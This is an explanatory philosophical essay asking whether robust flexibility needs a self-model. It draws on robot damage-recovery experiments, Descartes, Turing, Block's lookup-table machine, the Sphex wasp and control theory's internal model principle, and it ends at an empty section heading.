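# Does coping with unforeseen situations require a self-model?

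## The argument, step by step

A self-model is information that a system holds about itself and uses to choose what to do, such as the length of its legs or its place on a map. Philosophers, psychologists and engineers have had reason to ask whether an animal or a machine needs one to cope with situations that nobody prepared it for. For example, a walking robot might lose a leg.

*Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) describes experiments on a six-legged robot with 18 motors. The undamaged robot walked at 0.24 metres per second using a standard gait that engineers had designed by hand. With one leg missing, it walked at about 0.04 metres per second using the same gait. At the time, robots were usually built to handle damage by diagnosing the fault with sensors and then selecting a plan that engineers had written for that fault. Cully and colleagues object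 that engineers cannot foresee every situation, so this approach fails whenever the diagnosis is wrong or the plan is missing. Their robot made no diagnosis and had no plan for a lost leg, but it recovered to 0.21 metres per second by trying out gaits. Across four kinds of damage, a typical recovery took about a minute and eight trials.

According to an old line of argument, any system that copes in this way must carry a model of itself.

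### The premises

1. The situations that a system may meet outrun any finite list of responses.
2. A system that copes with them must therefore generate its responses from a model of what would happen if it acted in one way or another.
3. What would happen depends on the system's own body, position and abilities, so the model must include the system.
4. Hence robust flexibility (reliable performance across situations that nobody listed) needs a self-model.

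The robot shows why the first premise is attractive. If each of its six legs can be intact, shortened by half, unpowered or missing, its body can be in 4⁶ = 4,096 conditions, not counting stuck joints, heavy loads or mud. A leg can also snap at any point along its length, so the list could be extended indefinitely.

According to the second premise, a controller with a model can run candidate gaits internally, compare the predicted results and send only the best gait to the motors, so nobody has to write down a response for each kind of damage. But the conclusion also depends on the assumption that a response can come only from a stored list or a predictive model, which the first premise does not support. If there is another source, the conclusion does not follow, however long the list of situations grows.

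The same motor commands plainly have different effects on a body with six legs and a body with five, but the third premise's inference from "depends on" to "must include" is less clear. The effect of a step also depends on gravity, yet a walking machine that never leaves the Earth needs no internal state that represents gravity, because its designers can build that constant value into the gait. They could do the same with the properties of a body that never changed. The premise is therefore most persuasive when the system's body, position or abilities vary while it operates, as when it loses a leg.

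### Descartes and the later additions

The first premise goes back to Part V of René Descartes's *Discourse on the Method* (1637). Descartes imagined machines that looked and moved like human beings and gave two tests for telling them apart from people. First, such a machine could utter words but could not arrange them to answer whatever anyone said in its presence. Second, it might do some things better than any person but would fail at others, which would show that it worked only by the arrangement of its parts. He wrote that reason is "a universal instrument", whereas a machine's organs need a particular arrangement for each action. He concluded that no machine could hold enough organs to handle every situation in life.

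Wheeler (2008) shows in *God's Machines* that Descartes's machines could do more than match each stimulus to a fixed movement. In Descartes's physiology, a stimulus tightens a nerve fibre, the fibre opens a pore in the brain, and "animal spirits" (a fine vapour) flow down a tube to the muscles. The flow can also reshape the brain around the tubes, so that the same stimulus has a different effect later on. Descartes thus allowed his machines some simple learning and memory, but held that each mechanism works only within its own domain. Wheeler gives a modern example in Barbara Webb's robot cricket, which finds a singing male by turning towards the ear that vibrates more strongly. Its circuits respond to the rhythm of that one song and sounds with a different rhythm don't steer it, so the mechanism works very well for finding crickets but can't do anything else.

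How strong Descartes meant his claim to be depends on his phrase *moralement impossible*. Wheeler, following the Descartes scholar John Cottingham, reads it as "impossible for all practical purposes", though other scholars read it differently. On Cottingham's reading, Descartes was making an empirical bet about how many mechanisms one machine could hold, and he accepted that later science might prove him wrong.

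Descartes also drew a different conclusion from the numbered argument. He concluded that people have reason, a faculty of an immaterial mind, not that they have an internal model of their own bodies. The passage contains nothing like the third premise.

A model also can't simply take over the role Descartes gave to reason. Wheeler retells a story by the philosopher Daniel Dennett about a robot that must fetch its power source from a room with a bomb in it. The power source and the bomb are both on a wagon. The robot works out that pulling the wagon will bring the power source along, so it pulls, without working out that the bomb will come too. An improved robot checks every side effect of every plan before it moves, and so never moves. The story illustrates the frame problem in its broad form, which is how a system can pick out what is relevant without first examining everything. Both robots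 can work out what their actions would do, but they fail at choosing which consequences to work out. Wheeler concluded in 2008, before today's large trained networks, that attempts to mechanise general reasoning had not met Descartes's challenge.

The second premise has a clearer source in the psychologist Kenneth Craik's *The Nature of Explanation* (1943). Craik defines a model as any physical system whose parts stand in relations similar to those of the process it imitates. His example is Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers that looks nothing like the sea but combines oscillations as tides do. He proposed that thought works similarly, by translating outside events into symbols, deriving further symbols from them, and translating the result back into a prediction. An organism with a small-scale model "of external reality and of its own possible actions" could try out alternatives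 in its head and deal better with emergencies.

That proposal says an organism with such a model would react in a "fuller, safer, and more competent manner", which leaves open whether an organism without one could manage. The model also need not include the actor, since a list of possible actions and their usual effects would do. *A Strongly Embodied Approach to Machine Consciousness*, written more than sixty years later, suggests that the best way to represent possible actions may be to keep two models, one of the agent and one of its surroundings, and let them interact. It describes a human-like robot, built in a project called CRONOS, that has both. This is still only advice about design. Hauser makes the outright claim that some flexible behaviour requires a self-model in *Why know myself?*, and bases it on how a system represents its own location.

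### Terms

A *fixed rule-follower* is a system whose rules determine its responses and do not change while it operates. A *lookup table* is a stored list that pairs each possible input, or history of inputs, with a response, so the only computation is finding the right entry. A *policy* is the full mapping from what a system has observed (and its goal, if it has one) to what it does, however that mapping is produced. Every lookup table gives a policy, but a formula, a trained network or a planner can give one too. A *regulator* keeps some quantity within acceptable limits despite disturbances, as a thermostat does with room temperature.

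A *novel situation* is one for which neither the system's designers nor its training or evolution supplied a response. Novelty is always relative to a particular system or person. The robot's standard gait did not account for a missing leg, but the people who ran the test expected it.

A *world model* is internal information that is enough to predict what follows from an action in a given state. A *self-model* is an internal state that stands for some feature of the system itself, contributes to the choice of actions, and can be wrong and be corrected. The actual length of a leg is not a self-model, because it does not stand for anything. A serial number in memory that no process consults is not one either, because it does not contribute to the choice of actions. Nor is a leg length that engineers fixed in the program, because nothing can revise it.

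A *designed self-model* is one that engineers built in as a separate, identifiable component. An *implicit self-model* is information about itself that a learned system develops without anyone building it in. A trained network may therefore have a self-model even if no part of it is labelled "self". *In-context adaptation* is a change in a trained network's behaviour that comes from recent experience held in its memory, while its weights (the numerical connection strengths set during training) stay fixed.

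Control engineers and roboticists use the phrase "internal model" for different things. Winfield (2014), in *Robots with Internal Models*, explains that in control theory it typically means a set of equations for the plant, the thing under control, that represent the surroundings only as certain disturbances. His own robots carry a simulation of both the robot and its surroundings. When the plant is the machine's own body, a control engineer's internal model may be a self-model that includes almost nothing about the machine's surroundings.

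### Grades of self-model

Self-models differ greatly in what they require of a system. The table lists them from least to most demanding, though a system may have a later kind without having all the earlier ones.

| Self-model | What it stands for | How it could be wrong after the robot loses a leg |
|---|---|---|
| Stored body parameter | One feature of the body, such as the length of a leg | It still holds the old length |
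| Marker of one's position | Where the system is on a map | It runs ahead of the robot, because each stride now covers less ground |
| Simulation of one's body | How the body moves when the motors turn | It still has six legs |
| Model of one's attention or knowledge | What the system is attending to, or how far its predictions hold | It still rates the old predictions as reliable |
| Experienced self | The system as the subject of its own experience | Nobody has an agreed way to tell |

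*Why know myself?* uses the blue dot that marks your position in a phone's navigation app as an analogy. When roboticists write about self-models, they usually mean the body simulation. The model of one's own knowledge is less familiar. In *Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents*, Haber, Mrowca and colleagues (2018) gave a simulated agent one network that predicts the consequences of its actions and a second, the "self-model", that tracks the first network's errors. The agent then chose actions that would challenge its own predictions, which led it to explore. On the related case of attention, *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems* (2024) cites work in which an artificial agent's model of attention improved its control over its attention. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) describes networks that intervene on their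 own working parts and learn to predict the results, so the self being modelled is a network rather than a body.

Neither the three premises nor the conclusion mentions experience, and a corrected number for the length of one leg is enough to meet the definition of a self-model. Someone who accepts the whole argument is therefore committed only to a self-model in this minimal sense.

### What "require" can mean

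If the conclusion is a claim of logic, it means that no possible system could be robustly flexible without a self-model. One coherent description of a robustly flexible system that lacks a self-model would refute it, even if that system needed more memory than anyone could build. Hauser makes a claim this strong about one sophisticated form of flexibility, which he thinks a system without a self-model could not achieve "even in principle".

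The conclusion can be read as a claim about realistic limits, that no system without a self-model could cope with unforeseen situations using the memory it can carry and the time it has before it must act. An impossibly large table would not refute this claim. A critic would need a system that could run, for example, on a damaged robot's onboard computer within a few trial walks. Descartes's claim was also about practical limits.

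The weakest claim is that a self-model helps systems learn faster or recover better, though systems without one can still cope. This is the easiest of the three claims to test. *On the origins of self-modeling* (Kwiatkowski, Hu and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of training six simulated robots with the same amount of data. In one, the controller learned directly from reward. In the other, the data first trained a model to predict how the robot moves, and the controller then practised inside that model. The advantage of the second method grew with the number of independent movements the robot's joints allow. The correlation was strong (R² = 0.90 with 1,000 recorded states), but six robots is a small sample. In a test on a physical robot with 12 such movements, the self-model improved performance by 3,000 per cent. That figure is not very informative, because the robot without the self-model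 never managed to walk forward, so almost any progress would be a huge percentage improvement.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues open by calling self-modelling "essential for adaptive behavior" and end by suggesting that simple organisms with few tasks can "get away with" a single, rather unadaptive behavioural model. Their measurements fit the second claim better, since controllers trained without the self-model, on far more data from the ordinary simulator, arrived at very similar gaits. The experiment supports the view that a self-model is useful, and perhaps necessary in practice where data are scarce and the body is complicated.

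### The replies

One reply is that finite rules can produce an unlimited range of responses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing* explains that the point of Turing's definition of computation was to encode unlimited effects in a finite "table of behaviour". A second reply is that a feedback regulator can measure an error and counteract it without information about what caused the error or about itself. A third is that a system can learn what works by trying things, as the six-legged robot did, although its predicted speed for each gait came from a simulation of its own undamaged body.

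## What finite rules and lookup tables can cover

The first premise contrasts an endless supply of situations with a finite list of responses. But a finite set of rules need not be a list of responses. More than seventy years ago, Alan Turing criticised an argument that overlooks this difference.

### Turing on rules of conduct

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replied to nine objections to the idea that machines could think. The eighth, the argument from informality of behaviour, uses traffic lights as an example. A driver may follow the rule of stopping at red and going at green, but a fault may switch on both lights together. The driver may decide that it is safest to stop, which may cause another difficulty later. Turing agrees that nobody seems able to write rules of conduct for every eventuality, even for traffic lights. He objects to the inference that a person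 who lived by a definite set of rules would be no better than a machine, that no such set of rules exists, and that people therefore cannot be machines.

The same reasoning would prove that dogs are not animals, because all cats are animals and dogs are not cats. Turing calls this mistake an undistributed middle, though logicians today would usually call it denying the antecedent. Even if living by a rule book is enough to make something a machine, something that doesn't live by one could still be a machine.

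Turing suspects that people miss the mistake because they confuse "rules of conduct" with "laws of behaviour". Rules of conduct are precepts that a person can be conscious of and act on, such as stopping at red lights. Laws of behaviour are laws of nature as they apply to a body, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". The argument's logic improves if it is about laws of behaviour, because Turing accepts that such laws govern every machine and that anything they govern completely is some sort of machine. But the argument must then claim that no complete laws of human behaviour exist, and nobody has grounds for that. We can easily see that people don't have a complete set of rules of conduct, but only scientific observation could find laws of behaviour, and no amount of unsuccessful searching would show that there are none.

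Turing supported this with a small program he had set up on the Manchester computer. It used 1,000 units of storage, took in a sixteen-figure number and replied with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict its answer to a number they had not tried. He allowed an observer a thousand years, enough for about 16 billion replies at one every two seconds. There are about 10¹⁶ possible questions, so the observer would have seen the answers to fewer than two in every million.

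The same caution applies to animals and robots. If an observer watches an animal handle a series of unusual situations and can't find a rule behind its behaviour, that is weak evidence that no fixed rule produces the behaviour, and even weaker evidence that an internal model does.

### Rules that cover cases nobody listed

Turing's program also shows how much smaller a rule can be than a list of its results. Writing out all the program's replies would take about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ digits.

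Levesque's *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009) gives an example that is easier to inspect. A person who cannot add sits in a room and receives sheets of paper, each listing twenty ten-digit numbers. The person must return the sum of each list by using Book A, which has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, each with ten billion subsections, and so on for twenty levels. The first number selects a chapter, the second selects a section, and so on until the twentieth leads to a printed answer. With 10¹⁰ choices at each of twenty levels, the book needs (10¹⁰)²⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ answers.

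Book B is more like a pamphlet. It contains a ten-by-ten table that gives the sum of any two digits, and instructions for using the table to add one digit to a three-digit number. Following the instructions, the reader repeats this step for each of the twenty digits in a column, starting with the number carried over from the previous column. The reader works through the columns from right to left, writing down the last digit of each total and carrying the rest. The reader doesn't need to know what a number is to follow this procedure. It gives the right answer for all 10²⁰⁰ sheets, although nobody has ever worked out more than a tiny fraction of those sums. Levesque thinks one more page would extend it to lists of any length.

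Book B still contains a small table, whose size the designer can choose. Handling digits in pairs requires a table of 10,000 entries but takes fewer steps, while working in binary requires only four entries but takes more. Because designers can trade storage for computation in this way, they rarely have to choose strictly between rules and a table.

The essay *Artificial Addition* describes an imaginary world in which people can add but don't know how they do it, so teams of experts type arithmetical facts into calculators by hand. The experts could truthfully report that their tables always leave out some sums. But they would be wrong to conclude that no finite device could handle every sum, and the first premise can lead to the same mistake.

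Other rules work without anyone knowing what they will produce. Turing describes a search for a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. A machine can test each number from 51 upward until one passes, which happens at 81. The programmer had to know how to recognise an answer, but not what it was. In another of Turing's examples, Tommy's mother puts up a notice in the hall telling him to call at the cobbler's on his way to school and to destroy the notice once he has her shoes. The same notice works however many mornings the cobbler takes.

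Turing argues that fixed rules can also cover learning, even though a learning system seems to change its rules. He asks how a machine's rules can change if they should describe completely how it will react, whatever its history. His answer is that the learning procedure stays the same and only lesser rules change, ones with "only an ephemeral validity". He compares this with the Constitution of the United States, presumably because it sets out a stable procedure for making laws that come and go. In one of his own "child machines", a fixed procedure made events less likely to recur if they came shortly before a punishment signal, and more likely to recur if they came shortly before a reward signal.

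The rules a learning machine acts on change while it operates, but the procedure that changes them does not. Whether the machine counts as a fixed rule-follower depends on whether we count only that procedure or also the rules it changes. The same question arises for trained networks that adapt while their weights stay fixed.

A learning rule need not contain a self-model either. In answering the claim that a machine cannot be the subject of its own thought, Turing says that a machine might predict the effect of alterations in its own structure, and that it might observe the results of its own behaviour and modify its programs to achieve some purpose more effectively. To predict those effects, the machine would need information about itself, but to modify its programs after the fact, it may need only a record of which outputs came before good results.

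### Exceptions to exceptions

A short procedure can cover all of addition because every sum, however long, consists of the same ten digits arranged in columns. Whoever writes the procedure can therefore prove in advance that it will always work. But if the reader of Book B receives a sheet with a smudged digit, the book has no instruction for it, because its author provided for every list of numbers but not for a mark that isn't a number.

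Driving is full of cases like the smudged digit. A rule can require a driver to stop when red and green show together. But a police officer may then wave the driver on, so the rule needs an exception, and an ambulance may be coming through the junction, so the exception needs one too. If 30 yes-or-no features of a junction can affect what a driver should do, they can combine in 2³⁰ ways, more than a billion. Priorities such as "obey the officer rather than the lights" shorten the list of rules enormously, but they don't help with a feature that nobody thought to include, such as snow covering the lamps.

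So the first premise holds for lists of conditions and actions in an open environment, meaning one where nobody can settle beforehand which features will matter. People who write such lists will leave gaps because their foresight and labour are limited. Turing accepted at least this much. But this conclusion does not extend to every finite set of rules, and it does not support the further claim that whatever fills the gaps must be a predictive model.

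A list of gaits for 4,096 conditions of the six-legged robot's body would fit easily in its memory, but would have no entry for a leg that had snapped a third of the way along. A shorter formula that takes the length of each leg as an input could cover every possible break, provided that the controller can find out the lengths. The controller might measure each leg afresh at every moment and keep no record. If it instead stored the lengths, used them to choose a gait and revised them when the evidence changed, it would have a self-model of the least demanding grade. Compressing a system's list of responses to its own damage can therefore introduce a self-model, but does not have to. The robot could also do without the formula and try gaits until one worked.

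### The digger wasp

The digger wasp *Sphex* is the usual example of an animal running through a fixed list of steps. The engineer Dean Wooldridge described its behaviour in a 1963 book on the brain. The female stings a cricket, drags it to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance and goes inside to inspect. She then comes out and pulls the cricket in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects again. According to Wooldridge, this once happened forty times in a row. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for mechanical behaviour that looks intelligent. Dennett used the story for thirty years.

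*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces the anecdote to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who reported it in 1879. Fabre did repeat the trick forty times on one wasp, and other wasps in that colony behaved the same way. He then tried it on a second colony of the same species. After two or three rounds, a wasp there took the cricket by its antennae and dragged it straight in, and her neighbours eventually did the same. Fabre treated these wasps as an exceptional minority, without explaining why. Wooldridge probably took the anecdote from a popular biology book that described Fabre's forty repetitions and, immediately afterwards, a contrary result from the American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham, but he left that result out.

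The wasp that the Peckhams tested went back inside four times on the first day, four on the second and seven on the last before she pulled her prey straight in. Later researchers found similar variety. The ethologist Gerard Baerends could make wasps of another genus repeat the visit up to twenty times, but Walter Teschner found that a different species in that genus stopped after three or four. In the largest test Keijzer describes, from 1985, Jane Brockmann moved the prey of 31 wasps to fifteen positions around the nest. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all fifteen times, ten pulled the prey in from one of the new positions, five gave up looking for it, and four did not finish for other reasons.

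The repeated visit may also be useful. Teschner observed that some wasps go into the burrow to turn round, so a wasp that skipped the visit would have to learn a new way of getting into position. Brockmann thought that repositioning the prey was almost certainly an adaptation, because prey easily jams in the nest. She also listed six natural reasons why prey might be missing when a wasp comes out, so a moved cricket is not clearly a new situation for the wasp. Wasps may well have evolved a response to missing prey, and it may be the one that looks stupid when a person keeps moving the cricket.

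Some digger wasps also handled difficulties that no experimenter had arranged. Teschner watched one on a steep slope lose her caterpillar six times. On the seventh attempt she gripped it in the middle instead of at the front, pulled it above the opening and held it back with her legs while she turned. Baerends showed that his wasps looked after several nests at once, inspected each one, and adjusted the food they brought to what they found.

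The story fairly illustrates how a fixed sequence with no way out would fail, but it is misleading about wasps. It would also be weak evidence about self-models even if every wasp had repeated herself forty times. A response that weakened slightly each time would end the loop without any record of what the wasp had done. We cannot tell from the number of repetitions whether the wasps that escaped had such a fading response or something closer to a memory of their own actions.

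### A table that answers everything

Philosophers have also asked what would follow if a list covered every situation. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, credits the computer scientist John McCarthy with first mentioning the idea, in 1956. McCarthy and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, thought that a definition of thinking must consider how a machine arrives at its responses, because otherwise a machine that merely looked up its answers might count as thinking.

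The philosopher Ned Block gave the idea its first thorough treatment. In a Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), describes a machine that could pass an hour-long test in the following way:

1. Programmers consider every string of sentences that people could type in an hour. There are only finitely many, because typists have a limited speed and a limited set of keys.
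2. They keep the strings that read as conversations in which one party always replies sensibly. To make the replies consistent they might answer as one particular person, and Block suggests his Aunt Bertha.
3. The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the stored strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
4. The judge types C. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, picks one, and types its fourth sentence. It continues like this until the hour is over.

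Block wanted to refute the view that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone types. His machine has that capacity but, he argues, "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, that is because one of its programmers thought of the pun. Other philosophers later nicknamed the machine Blockhead.

A more compact version stores a tree. Each possible opening remark by the judge leads to one reply, each reply branches into everything the judge might type next, and so on. McDermott points out that the machine can then hold a whole conversation without keeping a record of its own replies, because the judge's remarks already determine them.

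He adds that each stored reply needs a time for every character, because Aunt Bertha would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, and a judge would notice if she didn't. The judges must also not compare notes, because the same table would govern all their conversations. The programmers must know the length of the test before they build the table.

Block extends the idea from conversation to a robot. Our sense organs might work just as well if their signals were rounded off finely enough, and we can at least imagine intelligent creatures whose eyes deliver pictures in black and white dots. Such a creature could receive only finitely many sequences of pictures in a given time, so programmers could in principle list them all and store a movement for each.

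No behaviour of bounded length logically requires a self-model, since a lookup table could produce the same behaviour. Consider any controller, however rich its self-model, that receives one of *s* possible sensor readings at each step and operates for at most *T* steps. A table can list the action the controller would take after every possible history of readings, or the probability of each action if the controller chooses randomly. A machine that looks up its history in this table will act exactly as the controller would. The table needs *s* + *s*² + … + *s*ᵀ entries, which is a finite number.

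A finite table can only handle conversations up to some maximum length, which is a real restriction. Block replies that people have limits too, since few could keep up a Turing test for ninety years. He concedes that if we ignore death, boredom and limited memory, people probably have an unlimited capacity that his machine lacks. This doesn't help a defender of self-models much, because the addition procedure can also handle numbers of any length, given unlimited paper, and it contains no information about the person who carries it out.

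### The size of the table

Suppose a keyboard has 30 symbols and a conversation lasts 100 keystrokes, enough for a sentence or two. There are 30¹⁰⁰ possible strings, or about 5 × 10¹⁴⁷. The observable universe is usually estimated to contain about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so a lookup table that covered every string would have to store about 5 × 10⁶⁷ strings per atom. Doubling the number of keystrokes squares the number of strings.

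Most of those strings are gibberish, but leaving them out still leaves a huge number. Block considers an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words. He supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain 100 such sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings. The tree needs only one reply to each remark, so if the judge contributes half of the sentences, the figure falls to about 10⁷⁵⁰. It would have to be higher, because the judge can type nonsense and the machine must have a reply ready. A robot with eyes would need far more entries, because a single picture of 100 by 100 black or white dots can take about 10³⁰¹⁰ forms, and the robot would need to look more than once.

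Levesque makes the same point about Book A. Even with his more generous figure of 10¹⁰⁰ atoms, each atom would have to hold 10¹⁰⁰ of the sums. In 2009 he estimated that people could build a store of at most roughly 10²⁰ numbers. A book of that size would have a 1 in 10¹⁸⁰ chance of containing the answer to a randomly chosen sheet. He also cites a 2007 analysis in which the computer scientist Stuart Shieber estimated, from very weak assumptions, how many bits anyone could physically store. All of Shieber's estimates fell well below what Book A would need, so on his figures the obstacle is physics, not current engineering.

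Block's main answer is that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence. That answer is sound, and it works against the claim that flexibility logically requires a self-model. Block also suggests that the machine might be physically possible, but this is much less convincing. It relies on matter being infinitely divisible in some part of the universe, so that all the tapes could fit into a space the size of a head.

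Block's stronger argument is that people are far from perfect in conversation. They get bored, lose track and misread questions, so a machine that did only as well as most people might manage with a relatively small number of conversation trees and some tricks like those in ELIZA. That program, written by Joseph Weizenbaum in 1966, imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words and turning remarks back into questions. A robot that stored gaits for the ten most common faults might likewise recover most of the time. Block says that such savings only postpone the combinatorial explosion. They make partial tables useful for common situations, but the argument for self-models concerns rare ones.

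Levesque goes further. He argues that once there are too many answers to look up, the only alternative is to take the numbers apart, work on the pieces and combine the results, and that any procedure that does this for all numbers deserves to be called "addition". A defender of self-models might try to argue in the same way that once a robot has too many possible situations to look up, it can only work out its responses from a model that includes itself.

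We understand sums well enough to say what any method of finding them must do, but nobody has a comparable account of everything that could get a damaged robot walking again. Even in arithmetic, methods can surprise people. Levesque mentions that in 1962 Karatsuba and Ofman published a way of multiplying two *n*-digit numbers in about *n*^1.585 steps, where the school method takes about *n*². For the robot, at least one method, trial and error, does not obviously use a model of the robot, so showing that the table is impossible rules out only one alternative to a self-model.

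Block also describes a device that avoids the combinatorial explosion. It stores the position and velocity of every particle in someone's body and calculates what that person would do next. A longer conversation needs more calculation but not a larger store, because the device solves the same equations repeatedly. But the device doesn't work as a counterexample to the need for self-models, because if the person's brain contains a self-model, an exact simulation of that brain contains one too.

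### Whether the table hides a self-model

McDermott argues that Block and his readers should compare a person with the whole table. They instead compare a person with the simple program that finds the entries, and naturally judge that program to be stupid. If cognitive scientists one day wrote a program that models a human mind, automatic rewriting rules could convert it into a table of its replies to every possible input, without anyone having to think up the replies. McDermott holds that if we credit the original program with intelligence, we should credit the table, as an optimised version of that program, with the same intelligence and a shorter lifespan.

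McDermott's argument matters for self-models because the table that imitates a controller is also made by working out the controller's actions in advance. Suppose the original controller stored the length of the robot's left front leg and lowered that figure whenever the robot's strides fell short. The table doesn't store the length, but it contains many positions that the robot reaches after readings that would have made the controller lower the figure. At all those positions, the robot acts as one with a short leg should. On his approach, one could say that this scattered set of positions serves the same function as the stored length.

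Under that interpretation, anything that behaved exactly like a system with a self-model would have one too. The claim that flexible behaviour requires a self-model would then be true whatever was inside the machine, so nobody could test it by looking inside. Roboticists who ask whether a controller has a self-model usually mean a state that they could find and alter to see what happens. The table machine's only changing state is its place in the table. That place reflects the whole history of readings, and no separate part of it stands for the leg, so the table has no self-model in the sense useful to an engineer.

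### Coping with novelty or removing it

If programmers give a table a response for every possible history, no situation is novel, because a novel situation is one for which nobody supplied a response. Robust flexibility meant reliable performance across situations that nobody listed, and these programmers have listed them all. A defender of self-models can therefore say that the table removes novelty instead of coping with it.

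If the programmers of Block's lookup-table machine finished their work last year, it cannot answer like a well-informed person when the judge asks about the latest events in the Middle East. The question is in the table, because the programmers could list every typable sentence without knowing anything about the world. But choosing good responses required knowledge of the world, and they didn't know about these events. Block suggests that they could make the machine imitate a Robinson Crusoe who has heard no news for twenty-five years, or reprogram it periodically.

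Choosing the responses would take the most work in building a lookup table for a robot. A simple program could generate every sequence of sensor readings, given enough time and storage. To fill in the movement for each sequence, the programmers would have to work out, for example, that certain readings indicate a missing middle leg and that a certain gait would carry a five-legged body forward. They would need a model of the robot, or a great many robots to experiment on. A robot using the finished table needs no self-model, because the programmers did the modelling or testing beforehand.

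This does not rescue the claim of logical necessity, because a table need not have makers. Block notes that his machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come about by cosmic accident. Suppose a robot's table arose that way, with a good movement listed for every history. No designer, training or evolution supplied its responses, so every situation is novel to it, yet it handles them all. The table exists by luck, but once it exists, its responses are as dependable as those of any other machine. The case is absurdly improbable, but that doesn't matter to a claim about what is possible.

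Compact rules raise a similar question about novelty. The procedure in Book B fixes the answer to every sum its readers will meet, including the many that its writer never considered. It makes more sense to say that people have supplied a response only when they have worked it out or tested it. If fixing the response by a rule were enough, no sum would be novel to a reader of Book B. Nothing would ever be novel to a learning machine either, because its learning rule fixes what it will do after any history, and the word "novel" would have no use. By the stricter standard, the reader of Book B copes with novel sums every day by following fixed rules, but those rules cover only sums.

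The defender has a better case against tables when memory and time are limited. These limits rule out a complete table for anything beyond a brief exchange through very simple sensors, so a robot in the real world has to compute at least some of its responses. This doesn't show that the robot needs a self-model, because a short procedure, a search and a learning rule can all fit in a small memory, and none of them has to represent the machine that runs it.

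## Feedback control of disturbances nobody listed

A feedback regulator also fits in a small memory, and its designers don't have to list the possible causes of trouble. The regulator measures how far a quantity is from its target, which engineers call the error, and acts to reduce it. A room may cool because of a frost, an open window or a cracked pane. A thermostat turns on the heating in all these cases because it measures only the temperature.

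### Cancelling a load of unknown size

Suppose that a headwind would slow a car by 8 km/h if its cruise control did not respond. A simple controller might apply a correction of three times the current error. The car would then settle at 2 km/h below its target, because an error of 2 produces a correction of 6, which leaves an error of 2. A larger multiple would shrink the error but could never remove it, since without an error there would be no correction.

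A controller that accumulates error does better. Each second, it adds half the current error to a running total and uses that total as its correction.

| Time (seconds) | Error (km/h) | Correction (km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 7.5 |

After ten seconds the error is below 0.01 km/h. If the load is *d* and the correction is *u*, the error is *e* = *d* − *u*. Adding *ke* to the correction at each step makes the next error (1 − *k*)*e*, which shrinks towards zero for any *k* between 0 and 2, whatever the size of *d*. The correction can stop changing only when the error is zero, and it then equals the load, even though the controller was never given the load's size.

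The controller also tolerates changes in the car. If the engine weakens so that each unit of correction has only 80 per cent of its former effect, the car still reaches its target speed, but the error shrinks by 40 per cent a second instead of 50, and the total climbs to 10 instead of 8.

The running total is an internal state that guides action and is corrected by errors, so it meets part of the definition of a self-model. But it doesn't stand for any particular feature of the car. A total of 8 could result from a headwind, a rubbing brake or both. An engineer who knew that the air was still and the road flat could work out the brake's drag from the total, but the controller has nothing that distinguishes the car's condition from the weather.

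### The internal model principle

In *The Internal Model Principle for Linear Multivariable Regulators* (1975), the control theorists Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham studied linear systems, in which effects are proportional to their causes and add together. They considered regulators that cancel a disturbance completely and keep doing so after small changes in the system's own parameters, such as a slightly weaker engine. They proved that such a regulator needs feedback of the quantity it regulates and, inside the feedback loop, a model of "the dynamic structure" of the outside signals.

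The "model" here can be very simple. A constant load stays the same over time, and the running total reproduces this by holding steady when the error is zero. To cancel a load that rises and falls in a regular wave, the regulator needs an oscillator with the same period, while feedback sets the oscillator's strength and timing. *Fundamentals of Internal-model-based Control Theory*, a textbook chapter, contrasts this approach, which requires knowing only the class a signal belongs to, with methods that require the signal's complete past, present and future. Wonham (2018) describes the principle as a generalisation of the constant-signal generator in PID controllers, the standard industrial type, which combine a running total with responses to the current error and its rate of change.

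So designers who can't list the disturbances must still choose a class of them. If the car climbs a hill that gets steadily steeper, adding 1 km/h to the load each second, the controller in the table leaves the car 2 km/h too slow for as long as the hill keeps steepening. A second accumulator, suitably adjusted, would remove this error. Isidori, Marconi and Praly (2012) report a similar result for regulators that adjust their own internal models. When the model omits part of the disturbance, some error remains, but it shrinks as the model improves. A regulator can therefore perform tolerably outside the class its designers chose, while a controller that relies on a list has no response to a disturbance missing from it.

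The principle requires a model of the source of the disturbance, not of the car. It also shows that a regulator can keep working after small changes to its own body without representing those changes, which counts against the third premise.

Thobani, in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, doubts that the principle requires a model of anything. He examines Wonham's more general version, which also covers nonlinear systems. Roughly, a controller has an internal model in this version if each state of the outside world corresponds to a different state of the controller and each controller state determines the next. Thobani describes a bicycle whose suspension spring meets these conditions as it rolls over ground that gradually levels out. The spring's length matches the height of the ground only because the ground is pushing on it at that moment, so nobody could detach the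 spring and use it to predict the next bump.

The definition would exclude the spring if it required the controller to keep matching the world after losing contact with it, but Thobani argues that it would still be too loose. He imagines a rock that contains a natural clock, such as radioactive decay. The first wave either throws the rock up the beach or drags it to the seabed. The rock's position then records how the waves began and its clock records how much time has passed, so its states can be grouped to match every later wave. Thobani concludes that a real model must make predictions that a system can use to guide its behaviour. The cruise control's running total does better than the rock on this test, because it drives the engine, but its only "prediction" is that the load will stay the same.

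### The homeostat

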